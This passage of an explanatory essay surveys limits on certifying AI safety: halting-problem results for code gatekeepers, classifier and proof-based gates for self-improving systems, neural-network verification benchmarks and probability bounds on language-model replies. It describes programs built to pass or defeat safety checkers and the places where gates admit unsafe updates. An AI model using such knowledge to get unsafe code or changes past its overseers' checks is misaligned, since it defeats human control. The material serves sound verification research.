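def contrary(p):
    if stops(p, p):
        while True:
            pass
```

When `contrary` runs on its own code, it loops forever if `stops` predicts that it will stop, and it stops if `stops` predicts that it will loop forever. The prediction is wrong either way, so `stops` cannot exist.

If a program stops, we can confirm this by running it until it does. But no procedure can confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it will never stop. If one could, we could run that procedure alongside any program to determine whether the program stops, and no method can do that for every program.

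Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every property of what a program computes, except properties that all programs have or all lack. The proof hides the halting problem inside another question. Take a program M that may or may not stop, and a second program that breaks some rule. Build a new program that runs M without any visible effect and then behaves like the rule-breaker. It breaks the rule exactly when M stops, so a perfect checker for the rule would also solve the halting problem. (If doing nothing already breaks the rule, the same construction works with a second program that keeps it.)

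However, a checker can always decide some properties of a program's text, such as whether a Python file has import statements only for approved modules, which the coding agent's import predicate requires.

### A program whose safety depends on an open problem

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, applies these results to an AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper, which decides from the code whether to run them. One rule bans a single operation, called opening the safe. This program follows one of the paper's examples:

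```python
n = 4
while is_sum_of_two_primes(n):
    n += 2
open_safe()
```

In 1742, Christian Goldbach conjectured that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is true, the loop never ends and the program is safe. If it is false, the program opens the safe when it reaches the first counterexample. No counterexample exists below 4 × 10¹⁸, so any test of reasonable length will find nothing wrong.

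Goldbach's conjecture was apparently still open in early December 2026, because *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026), posted on 4 December, calls it a conjecture. In September, the Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had proved a weaker, related statement about sums of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors. These numbers include all primes, but also others such as 8 and 12.

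A proof of the conjecture would let a gatekeeper clear the program immediately. The Riemann hypothesis, another famous problem, is equivalent to an inequality that a program can test for each whole number. Until recently, no gatekeeper could have cleared a program that opens the safe when the inequality first fails. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis obtained with the help of Anthropic's Claude (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). A gatekeeper can now use that proof to clear the program.

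The proof also has to be about the right statement. Karazoupis wrote a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It tests whether a difference is zero instead of whether two numbers are equal, but Lean's whole-number subtraction never goes below zero. The primes 3 and 3 therefore pass the test for every even number from 6 upwards. Six proof checkers accepted the proof, though it was wrong about 999,997 of the 999,998 numbers in a later audit. A gatekeeper that relied on this proof would have cleared the Goldbach program for no good reason.

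Even with an endless supply of correct proofs, a checker could not clear every safe program. A checker that eventually cleared every safe program and no unsafe ones could also be used to identify every program that runs forever, which Turing's argument rules out.

### Confirming violations and confirming compliance

Pérez-Acle asks two questions about each rule. The first is whether some procedure can eventually identify every program that breaks the rule without ever flagging one that follows it. The second is whether some procedure can eventually identify every program that follows the rule without ever passing one that breaks it.

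| Rule | Can violations be confirmed? | Can compliance be confirmed? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every customer | No | No |

A checker can catch a violation of the ban by running the program and waiting for the safe to open. The confidentiality rule is harder to check because the paper's observer ignores timing. If one copy of the program has published a line and the other has published nothing, the second copy may never publish anything, which would leak the secret, or it may just be slow.

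For the rule about answering customers, too, no checker can confirm every violation or every case of compliance. The rule is a liveness property, so however long a customer has waited, an answer could still come. Compliance can't always be confirmed either, because a program could run M for n steps when customer number n writes, and refuse to answer if M has stopped by then. This program answers everyone exactly when M never stops, so confirming its compliance would mean confirming that M never stops, which no checker can do for every such M.

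A general theorem underlies all three rows. A procedure can confirm that a program belongs to a category defined by visible behavior exactly when finite records of events settle membership and a program can list those records. For example, a record that ends with the safe opening proves that a program opened the safe, but no finite record proves that it never will, because the next step could open it. Pérez-Acle therefore advises writing rules that require a visible act where possible, such as calling an audit function on a particular input, because nothing the program does after the call can undo its compliance.

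The safe programs that a gatekeeper misses need not be huge or obscure. For any sound procedure that certifies safe programs, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that the procedure misses and that is only slightly longer than the procedure itself. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A sound procedure can never issue that certificate, because the program would then open the safe. The search therefore never ends, and the program is safe. Pérez-Acle built such programs against four simple certifiers of 64 to 409 characters. Each program was fewer than 950 characters longer than its certifier, and none received a certificate or opened the safe. If the missed program is added to the list of approved ones, the new list misses another program built the same way.

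### The price of a time limit

Many systems limit how long a program may run. If the limit is T steps, a checker can get the right answer by running the program for T steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right can't be much faster in the worst case.

The proof uses a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, then opens the safe if the checker clears it and does nothing if the checker rejects it. Any verdict that leaves the program time to act is wrong, so a checker that is always right must use nearly the whole limit on this program, up to a constant factor. Pérez-Acle tried eight checkers with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, each against the program written to defeat it. The checker that ran the program for the full limit was always right, and the other seven were always wrong, including one that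 ran the program for half the limit and one that searched its text for the forbidden operation.

Real computers have finite memory, so for them the question is answerable in principle. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states, so if it hasn't opened the safe after 2ᵐ steps, it is repeating itself and never will. For a program with just 64 bits of memory, checking this could take about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ steps, or 585 years at a billion steps per second. A checker that is always right also needs roughly as much memory as the programs it checks, so a small fixed gate cannot correctly assess every larger successor from its code alone. The small proof checkers that can guard self-modification avoid this problem because the successor comes with a proof.

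### How often do ordinary programs cause trouble?

These theorems are about worst cases. To see how typical programs behave, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million at random, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% were unsafe, and most of those opened the safe almost immediately.

An 8-step test missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions but missed 30.2% of those with 24 instructions. For unsafe programs with 24 instructions, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Across all program lengths, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

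Longer tests did not remove every kind of error. The confidentiality test compares what two copies have published when time runs out, and it kept wrongly rejecting up to 0.37% of compliant programs. Pérez-Acle examined the rejections at 1,024 and 4,096 steps and found that in every case both copies were publishing the same endless sequence at different speeds.

Random programs are a poor model of what a capable system would submit. The Goldbach program passed every test up to a million steps, and nobody would expect to find it by drawing instructions at random. The figures are encouraging about accidental violations, but a self-improving system searching for high-scoring candidates can find the rare programs that the gate wrongly passes.

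### Finite machines and systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that limiting systems to finite hardware does not make safety checkable in general. A checker can search through every state of one fixed system, but the search may take too long to finish. Perfect play in chess, for example, is computable but out of reach because there are about 10⁴⁴ positions. And no algorithm can decide whether a property holds on *every* finite configuration of hardware. This follows from a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. His proof encodes the run of a program as a finite structure that exists only if the program stops.

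An owner seldom needs a guarantee for every possible machine. The email agent runs one configuration at a time, and its owner can check a new one before installing it. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a self-modifying system does need that guarantee, because nobody knows which configuration it will produce next.

The paper therefore turns to self-modification. Let Φ be an update procedure that turns each program x into its successor Φ(x). No algorithm can tell, for every x, whether the update leaves x's safety status unchanged. Rice's theorem rules this out because whether the status changes is a property of what x computes. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate of safety.

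That conclusion goes further than the theorem, which assumes that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. An update procedure with a sound gate never does this, because it keeps the current version whenever the gate rejects a candidate. Similarly, an email agent whose messages all pass through a fixed, sound checker can keep changing indefinitely while its contract still holds. The impossibility results mean that a sound gate must reject some safe updates, which makes it incomplete but not unsafe.

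Gumbau Mezquita also considers having a second AI supervise the first, a third supervise the second, and so on, but argues that any supervisor able to judge a fully general system must be fully general too, so each new level has the same problem. This is a fair objection to supervisors that judge behaviour from code, but it is weaker if the supervised system must supply a proof that a simple checker can confirm.

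### Safe, trusted and as capable as a person

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, derive a different limit from the same kind of self-reference. Their theorem depends on three definitions:

- **Safe.** The system never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer.
- **Trusted.** People assume that the system is safe.
- **AGI (artificial general intelligence).** Whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

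Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can be all three. In the simplest case, the system A always gives a deterministic answer when asked whether a program halts. Consider a program G that queries A about whether G itself halts. G loops forever if A answers that it halts, and stops otherwise. A safe system cannot answer that G halts, because that answer would be false. So G does halt, and anyone who assumes that A is safe can prove this in a few lines, but A can never give that answer. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to systems that answer partly at random, and to two other tasks, planning and finding paths through a graph.

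The theorem is correct but shows little about whether AI can match people in general. G is built to defeat A, and a second AI system could certify it as easily as a person could. People have similar blind spots. For example, nobody can truthfully answer "no" to the question "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" The definition of AGI is also strict, since a single puzzle that a system can't solve disqualifies it. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their definitions are strict and that looser ones may be good enough in practice. Their definition of safety covers false claims, not harm, so a system could meet it and still delete someone's files.

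### Admitting only what can be verified

Designers can avoid these limits by giving up on judging every program. Gumbau Mezquita attributes one version of this reply to Melo and colleagues (2025), who propose restricting AI systems to finite designs that always halt. Pérez-Acle gives the general condition. Let P be all the programs that satisfy the rule, O the ones that the gate is obliged to admit, and A the ones that it actually admits. The gate does its job if:

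> O ⊆ A ⊆ P

Such a gate admits every program in O and none outside P, but need not admit the rest of P. Pérez-Acle proves that a gate that always reaches a verdict can do this exactly when an algorithm can decide membership in some set A that contains O and lies within P. If the gate may leave some programs waiting forever, it is enough for a procedure to confirm every member of A. The proof is constructive, because the algorithm that recognizes A can serve as the gate. When O equals P, the gate must be a perfect checker, so the impossibility result applies again.

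Several working systems have gates of this kind. The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier admits an extension program only if it can prove the program safe. With proof-carrying code, each program comes with a proof, and the gate only has to check it. SEVerA returns only agents whose contracts it has proved and rejects the others, whether or not they are safe.

The cruder the set A is, the more safe programs it leaves out. In an exhaustive study of tiny machines, Pérez-Acle admitted only those with no forbidden operation anywhere. This rule admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. For confidentiality, a rule that admitted only machines that publish nothing let through 35.3% of the safe machines with three states and 10.9% of those with five. A more sophisticated analysis would admit more safe programs, but every sound gate leaves out infinitely many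 if the language is general enough.

A checker can reject a safe program and still accept another that does the same thing. Suppose a programmer replaces `open_safe()` in the Goldbach program with an instruction to stop. The new version is obviously safe, and it behaves exactly like the original if the original was safe. The same edit works on any program, so banning an operation that software can recognize loses very little generality. Runtime monitors also use this approach when they block the forbidden operation instead of predicting whether it will occur. The method fails when the ban covers something that software can't recognize, such as misleading a customer.

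Requiring every program to finish is a more serious restriction. Suppose every program in some language is guaranteed to finish, and a computer can list those programs. Define a function that takes a number n, runs the nth program on n, and adds one to the result. This function always finishes, but it differs from the nth program on input n, so it isn't on the list and the language cannot express it. The restriction hardly matters for most business software, where a time limit and a fallback answer are usually acceptable. It matters more for a system that does open-ended research, where the length of a search can't be known in advance.

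### When the gate is a classifier

Weight changes seldom come with a proof, so a developer may train a classifier to judge them instead. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that such a gate cannot remain both safe and useful over an unlimited number of changes. At step n, let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change and TPRₙ (the true positive rate) the probability that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens sets two conditions:

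> Σ δₙ < ∞ and Σ TPRₙ = ∞

The first condition bounds the total risk. If a gate lets through 1% of unsafe changes, the chance that at least one has got through after 300 unsafe proposals is 95%. The gate must therefore become stricter over time to keep the total risk finite. The second condition requires that improvement never stop, since a gate that rejects everything would satisfy the first.

The two conditions conflict if safe and unsafe changes overlap, meaning that every set of features that safe changes can produce is one that unsafe changes can produce too. Under that assumption:

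> TPR ≤ C · δ^β, with β between 0 and 1

The proof has four steps:

1. Let A be the set of feature values that the gate accepts, and let P⁺ and P⁻ be the distributions of safe and unsafe changes. TPR is the share of P⁺ that falls in A, which equals the integral over A of the ratio dP⁺/dP⁻, weighted by P⁻.
2. Hölder's inequality, a standard result, bounds the integral of a product by the product of two separate integrals. For any α > 1, it gives TPR ≤ (∫(dP⁺/dP⁻)^α dP⁻)^(1/α) × δ^((α−1)/α).
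3. The first factor depends only on how different the two distributions are, so call it C. The second is δ^β, with β = (α−1)/α.
4. Suppose δₙ is at most c/nᵖ for some p > 1. Then Σ TPRₙ is at most C·c^β·Σ 1/n^(pβ), which is finite if pβ > 1. Choosing a large enough α ensures this, provided that C stays finite.

For example, take two bell curves of equal width whose centres are one standard deviation apart, and let δₙ = 1/n². With α = 3, β is 2/3 and C is about 2.72. The true positive rates then add up to less than 10, so on average the system accepts fewer than ten safe changes, however long it runs.

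### Where the figure of 87 comes from

Scrivens also works out the best possible result for a fixed number of steps. Suppose the system proposes a million changes and the false acceptance rates may add up to 1. The best strategy is to spread the risk evenly, so δ is one in a million at each step. For bell curves with separation Δ, the best classifier achieves:

> TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. One millionth of the curve lies below −4.753, so Φ⁻¹(δ) = −4.753. Adding a separation of 1 gives −3.753, and 0.0087% of the curve lies below that, so the classifier accepts 87 in a million safe changes. Scrivens compares this with about 500,000 for a gate based on proof.

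The figure of 87 is very sensitive to the separation. The same formula gives:

| Separation | Safe changes accepted per million |
|---|---|
| 0.09 | about 2 |
| 1 | 87 |
| 2 | about 2,950 |
| 3 | about 39,800 |
| 5 | about 597,000 |

In three simulated robot tasks, Scrivens measured separations of 0.059 to 0.091, which are so small that a classifier would be almost useless. But a classifier with much more informative features could outperform the proof-based gate.

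The risk budget is stricter than it looks, because it equals the expected number of unsafe changes accepted only if every proposal is unsafe. If 1 in 100 proposals is unsafe, the gate can accept 1 in 10,000 unsafe changes and still average only one accepted unsafe change per million proposals. It would then accept about 0.33% of the safe changes, or more than 3,000.

Scrivens concedes that the impossibility theorem doesn't cover every risk schedule. If δₙ shrinks as slowly as 1/(n ln² n), its sum is still finite, and the best classifier may satisfy both conditions. The limit for a fixed number of steps still applies. The theory also assumes continuous changes to weights, so it may not apply to code edits or to weights that can take only a few values.

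### What the proof-based gate is compared with

The proof-based gate starts from a version that people have already tested. For a robot that must avoid obstacles, let m be the smallest distance to any obstacle in those tests. Let L be a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how far the robot's path can shift per unit of change in the weights. The gate only has to check that the new weights are less than m/L from the old ones, because then the path shifts by less than m and the robot still misses every obstacle.

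Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, tried both kinds of gate on a network with 240 weights that steered a simulated robot past three obstacles. All 18 classifier set-ups failed the two conditions. One deep network classified all 1,000 of its training examples correctly, yet its false acceptance rates added up to 52 or more. However, the test largely guaranteed these failures, because the classifiers either ran with roughly constant error rates, which always add up to infinity, or became so strict that they accepted almost nothing.

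The proof-based gate accepted 500 of 500 changes, all of them safe. But those changes were about 30 times smaller than the ones the classifiers judged. For changes as large as the classifiers', the gate accepts fewer than one in a million. The figure of 500,000 also assumes changes small enough for the gate to accept half of them. Small steps can add up to larger changes, and Scrivens repeats the full safety test whenever the system reaches the edge of the approved region, then draws a new region there. This improved a simulated robot arm without accepting any unsafe changes. But when Scrivens added obstacles, one of five runs accepted 6 unsafe changes in 400 checks. A large enough value of L would have prevented this.

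The two gates also use different information. A version's safety depends on its weights, so safe and unsafe versions cannot overlap if the gate takes all the weights into account. They overlap only when a classifier reduces the weights to a few features that discard the difference. The proof-based gate is itself a yes-or-no rule, and a classifier given the distance from the tested version could apply the same rule. The gates therefore differ mainly in that one has a proven safe region and the other relies on incomplete information, rather than in whether they use proof or classification.

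### From robots to language models

"Safe" has a narrow meaning in these trials. For the robot, it means avoiding three obstacles on a fixed list of routes. Scrivens's trial used GPT-2, a small 2019 language model from OpenAI, and a version counted as safe if its perplexity stayed below twice the starting value. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a model that wrote fluent instructions for a crime would pass.

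All 50 changes that Scrivens tested inside the approved region were safe by this standard, but so were 92 of the 100 outside it. Scrivens also estimated L from random trials, multiplying by five for caution. Dividing the margin of 16.31 by the estimate of 0.168 gives a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53, so the cap set the boundary. If any of the eight unsafe changes lay within 97 of the starting point, the estimate of L was too low.

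Scrivens's larger trial fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7.6 billion weights, for 200 steps. The gate accepted 158 steps based only on how far the weights had moved. The other 42 went to a safety test of ten adversarial prompts, which the model passed every time. When Scrivens repeated the trial with 50 prompts covering five kinds of attack, the model failed 20 of 49 safety tests, and the final version was unsafe by that standard. The gate still accepted steps at almost the same rate, because it measures only the distance moved and relies on the safety test to establish that the starting point is safe.

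For networks with up to 17,408 weights, Scrivens derived values of L mathematically, so the guarantee on the tested routes doesn't depend on an estimate. The radius of the approved region shrinks from 0.009 for a network with 84 weights to 0.00003 for one with 17,408. Scrivens calls computing such bounds for large language models the key open problem.

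## Can a predicate be proved of the neural network itself?

Scrivens calls for bounds on how far a network's behaviour can move when its weights change. A larger field of research keeps the weights fixed and proves how a network behaves across a whole range of inputs.

A checker on the email agent's outgoing mail has to run on every email. Formal verification happens before anyone uses the network, and a proof covers every input in a stated region, including inputs nobody tested. This is most useful where rejecting an output doesn't help, as with a car that has to steer somewhere within a fraction of a second.

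### Boxes and inequalities

Most of this research uses one simple kind of contract. The precondition confines each input number to an interval, so the permitted inputs form a box. The postcondition is a set of linear inequalities on the output numbers:

> ∀x: l ≤ x ≤ u ⇒ A·f(x) ≤ b

Here f is the network, l and u list the lowest and highest permitted values of each input, and each row of A and b gives one inequality, such as y₁ − y₂ ≤ 0. Most tools also accept several input boxes and inequalities joined by "or".

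The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers that describe the two aircraft, such as their speeds and the distance between them, and scores five advisories. The system issues the one with the lowest score. A designer might require that "no turn" never has the lowest score when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching. The box contains the distances, angles and speeds that count as "close ahead and approaching". A violation is a point in the box where "no turn" scores no higher than any of the other four advisories, which can be written as four linear inequalities on the scores.

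In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a solver for networks of this type, and used it to check ten properties of ACAS Xu. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that the original checks took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. Tools in the competition now get 116 seconds for each check.

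The other standard example is an image classifier that should not change its answer when the image changes imperceptibly. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers. The box allows each number to change by up to 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, and the postcondition requires the correct label to keep the highest score. Even if each number can only stay the same or move one step up or down, the box contains more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ images, so testing could never cover them all.

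### A network small enough to verify by hand

A neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and applies a simple function to the total. The most common function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. A neuron is active when its total is positive. This network has two such neurons:

> h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
> h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
> y = h₁ − h₂

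Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the predicate to prove is y ≥ 0. The simplest method records only the lowest and highest value that each quantity can take:

1. x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ does too.
2. x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1.
3. y is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1.

This bound is correct but too weak to prove the predicate. y could reach −1 only if h₁ were 0 and h₂ were 1 at the same time. But h₁ is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and h₂ is 1 only when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The intervals do not record that both neurons share the same inputs.

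A better method keeps a linear formula for each neuron. Since x₁ + x₂ is never negative, h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂. For h₂, the method uses the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU curve, which gives h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Then:

> y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = (x₁ + 3x₂ − 1)/2 ≥ −1/2

Both calculations are forms of bound propagation, which carries bounds from the inputs through each layer to the output. The second bound is tighter but still too weak, because the straight line overestimates h₂. Splitting on whether h₂ is active removes the overestimate:

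- **Active (x₁ ≥ x₂).** Here h₂ = x₁ − x₂, so y = 2x₂, which is at least 0.
- **Inactive (x₁ < x₂).** Here h₂ = 0, so y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.

Every input belongs to one of the two cases, so the predicate holds throughout the box. In this procedure, called branch and bound, a tool computes a bound, splits the problem if the bound is too weak, and repeats this for each part until it has proved every part or found an input that violates the predicate. If the predicate had been y ≥ 0.1, the single input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 would have refuted it, since it gives y = 0. Many tools therefore look for a counterexample before they attempt a proof.

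A tool can also split the box of inputs into smaller boxes, but in this example the splitting would never finish with plain intervals. On a small box of width w along the edge where x₂ starts at 0, intervals give y ≥ −w, and this bound approaches 0 as the boxes shrink but never reaches it.

### Why the number of cases can explode

The first neuron needed no split because it can never be negative on this box, and researchers call such neurons stable. Each unstable neuron can double the number of cases, so n of them can produce 2ⁿ. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, which could produce up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verification tools can still work because one good bound often settles an enormous number of cases at once.

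No known method avoids the explosion on every network. One set of problems in the competition, SAT ReLU, converts logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle lists conditions such as "a or b or not c" and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. The network has one input per letter, and its first output can reach 1 on a permitted input if and only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that handled every network quickly would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, but all known algorithms for these puzzles take exponential time in the worst case.

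Two networks that always give the same outputs can also differ in how hard they are to verify. Another set of problems, Relusplitter, uses networks rewritten so that stable neurons become unstable while the outputs stay the same. A developer who trains a network without regard to verification may therefore end up with a safe network that no tool can prove safe.

### What the tools can prove

VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020, runs the leading tools on hardware of equal cost. A tool gains 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe 16 regular benchmarks, which at least half of the entrants had voted to include, and 9 extended ones. The networks ranged from about 100 weights to 138 million. The table gives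 some examples:

| Benchmark | What the network does | Weights | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Steers a simulated drone | 275 | The drone settles into a stable state |
| ACAS Xu | Advises aircraft on turns | 13,000 | The advisory suits the situation |
| Collins RUL CNN | Predicts how long an aircraft part will last | 60,000–262,000 | Disturbed sensor readings change the prediction only slightly |
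| ml4acopf | Predicts settings for a power grid | 4,000–680,000 | Any breach of the grid's limits stays within a tolerance |
| TinyImageNet | Labels photographs | 3.6 million | Small pixel changes leave the label unchanged |
| VGGNet16 | Labels photographs | 138 million | Small pixel changes leave the label unchanged |

The best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points and the others receive a proportion of that, so the maximum for the regular track was 1,600 in 2025. In 2026 the regular track grew to 24 benchmarks, with 6 more in the extended track. The table gives the regular-track scores and leaves out five other tools that first entered in 2026.

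| Tool | 2025 (maximum 1,600) | 2026 (maximum 2,400) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | – | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,149.5 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,055.5 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 489.3 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 450.8 |

α,β-CROWN, which won in both years, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that propagates linear bounds but never splits, found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs. Much of the progress since Reluplex has therefore been in proving properties that hold, which is harder than finding a single violation. The success rate of 94% applies to problems that the entrants themselves chose, so it does not predict success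 on an arbitrary network.

Two researchers at Stony Brook University had Anthropic's Claude Code write most of Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, over two months. It settled only 56 fewer problems than α,β-CROWN, so AI can evidently help build verifiers as well as the systems that need them.

Verifiers have bugs. In 2026, NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and nnenum gave 58. Rounding also causes problems, because many tools assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. Permitting an error of one millionth swapped fifth and sixth place in the 2025 ranking. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require a proof that a separate program can check.

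Training a network to be easy to certify also lowers its accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen trained image classifiers this way. For changes of up to 2/255 per number, one of them labelled 84% of test photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the label robust for 66%. For changes of up to 8/255, those figures fell to 57% and 35%. Ordinary classifiers label well over 90% of the same photographs correctly.

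### Why this does not carry over to language models

The most obvious obstacle is size. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has about 500 times as many weights as the largest network in the competition. The competition includes two transformers, the type of network behind language models, but they classify images and have only two or three layers and about 70,000 weights. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) attributes the practical limit to memory, because standard tools need a network's weights and bounds to fit on a single processor. The paper adapts methods for training large models across several processors. But more hardware would not stop the bounds from getting looser as they pass through many layers.

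Text causes a different problem, which is how to describe the inputs a proof should cover. A box of images has a simple description and a clear meaning, but nobody has found an equally simple description for "all the ways of asking this question". With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens, and according to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), a verifier that can only query a model would need to try essentially all of them in the worst case. The number of prompts alone does not rule out a proof, since a box of images can contain far more images.

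The closest substitute uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model converts its tokens into. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) takes each word of a sentence, finds the embeddings of its synonyms, and forms the smallest convex region that contains them. The combined region covers every choice of synonyms. But it also contains points between the synonyms that match no word, so a proof can fail because of an input that no text could produce.

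Ladner and Althoff used such regions to test how closely simpler, interpretable networks match the layers of GPT-2. They could bound the mismatch one layer at a time, but no verifier could propagate the region through the whole model. They propose verifying each block separately, then showing that its outputs lie within the region verified for the next. At one layer, the regions they could handle were about five times too small for this.

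*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) treats GPT-2 as a whole and checks whether its next token stays the same throughout a tiny neighbourhood of an input's embeddings. Its method multiplies the estimated error by a safety factor. A factor of 1.5 allowed some wrong certificates, while a factor of 2 allowed none in 450 test cases on GPT-2 and a smaller model. This is good evidence that the certificates are correct, but it isn't a proof, because the bound had to be adjusted until the tests passed.

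Robustness may also be the wrong property to prove. Replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next token in 21% of Ladner and Althoff's cases. No proof of robustness can exist in those cases, but a reply that begins with a different word may be just as good.

The greatest difficulty is defining safety in terms of the network's outputs. Each output of ACAS Xu is the score of an advisory, so engineers can write "don't advise flying straight on" as inequalities. The outputs of a language model are scores for the next token. Engineers can use an inequality to rule out a particular word as the next token, but no region of these scores corresponds to "harmless answer". Whether the email agent's reply misleads a customer depends on the whole reply and on facts outside it. A threshold on a classifier's harm score is an inequality, but it covers only the harms that the classifier detects.

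### A verified filter for sentences

The competition's safeNLP benchmark comes closest to proving a safety property about language. One part concerns people who ask a chatbot whether it is human, a question that some laws require it to answer truthfully. The other concerns medical questions, where a chatbot could give harmful advice. The researchers who created the benchmark prepared each problem in four steps:

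1. They took a sentence such as "Are you a robot?" and generated versions with the same meaning by changing letters, words or the whole sentence.
2. A language model called Sentence-BERT converted each version into an embedding, which they represented with 30 numbers.
3. They drew the smallest box that contained all the versions.
4. A verifier had 20 seconds to prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the right label.

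The classifier has about 4,000 weights, well within the size the tools can handle. A chatbot could use it as a filter and answer any question the classifier recognizes with a prepared, truthful reply.

The proof covers only what happens after Sentence-BERT has embedded the question. It does not apply to a customer's wording that Sentence-BERT places outside every box. A box may also contain embeddings of sentences that mean something else. Most importantly, the proof is about how the classifier labels questions, not what the chatbot says in reply.

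### Bounding the probability of a bad reply

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses one fixed prompt and one deterministic checker instead of regions of numbers, and calculates how likely the model's reply is to pass. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so its replies form a tree in which every branch has a known probability. BEAVER repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished reply and runs the checker on each finished one.

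Suppose the replies found to pass have a total probability of 0.70, those found to fail have 0.12, and the remaining 0.18 is unexplored. The true probability of passing must then be between 0.70 and 0.88. These limits are certain, unlike an estimate from a sample of replies. If the developer requires at least 0.9, the prompt is already "risky" and BEAVER can stop.

The researchers tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion weights, using 300 prompts for each of three tasks. The prompts contained adversarial instructions, so the results don't describe ordinary use. For toxic language, BEAVER rated Llama-3.3-70B risky on 279 prompts and safe on one, and left 20 undecided. It rated the much smaller Qwen3-4B risky on 54 and safe on 142. Each prompt took about two minutes. Across the five models, BEAVER found 7.6 times as many prompts with a toxicity risk as a method that drew random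 replies using the same amount of computation.

This shows that size alone does not rule out proofs about language models. But the replies were at most 32 tokens long (roughly two sentences), and the number of possible replies grows exponentially with length. Any mistakes the checker makes also carry over to the guarantee. For toxicity, the checker was itself a classifier, and Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that properties such as harmfulness "have no complete formal specification".

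BEAVER also shows why nobody can prove that an ordinary language model meets the strictest requirement, that every output satisfies the predicate. The model gives every token a probability above zero. If the decoding step samples from all tokens, any text can appear, including texts that violate the specification, so the model does not meet the requirement. The requirement can be met only if something outside the network removes the violating outputs, as constrained decoding and runtime checkers do.

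### Guarantees about a sample of prompts

BEAVER's limits apply to one prompt, while users can write any prompt. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for describing a distribution of prompts. A developer arranges concepts or questions in a graph, and the program turns random parts of the graph into prompts. For example, a path through related questions becomes a conversation with several turns. A checker judges the model's replies, and a standard formula converts the number of passes into an interval that contains the true pass rate at a chosen confidence level, such as 95%.

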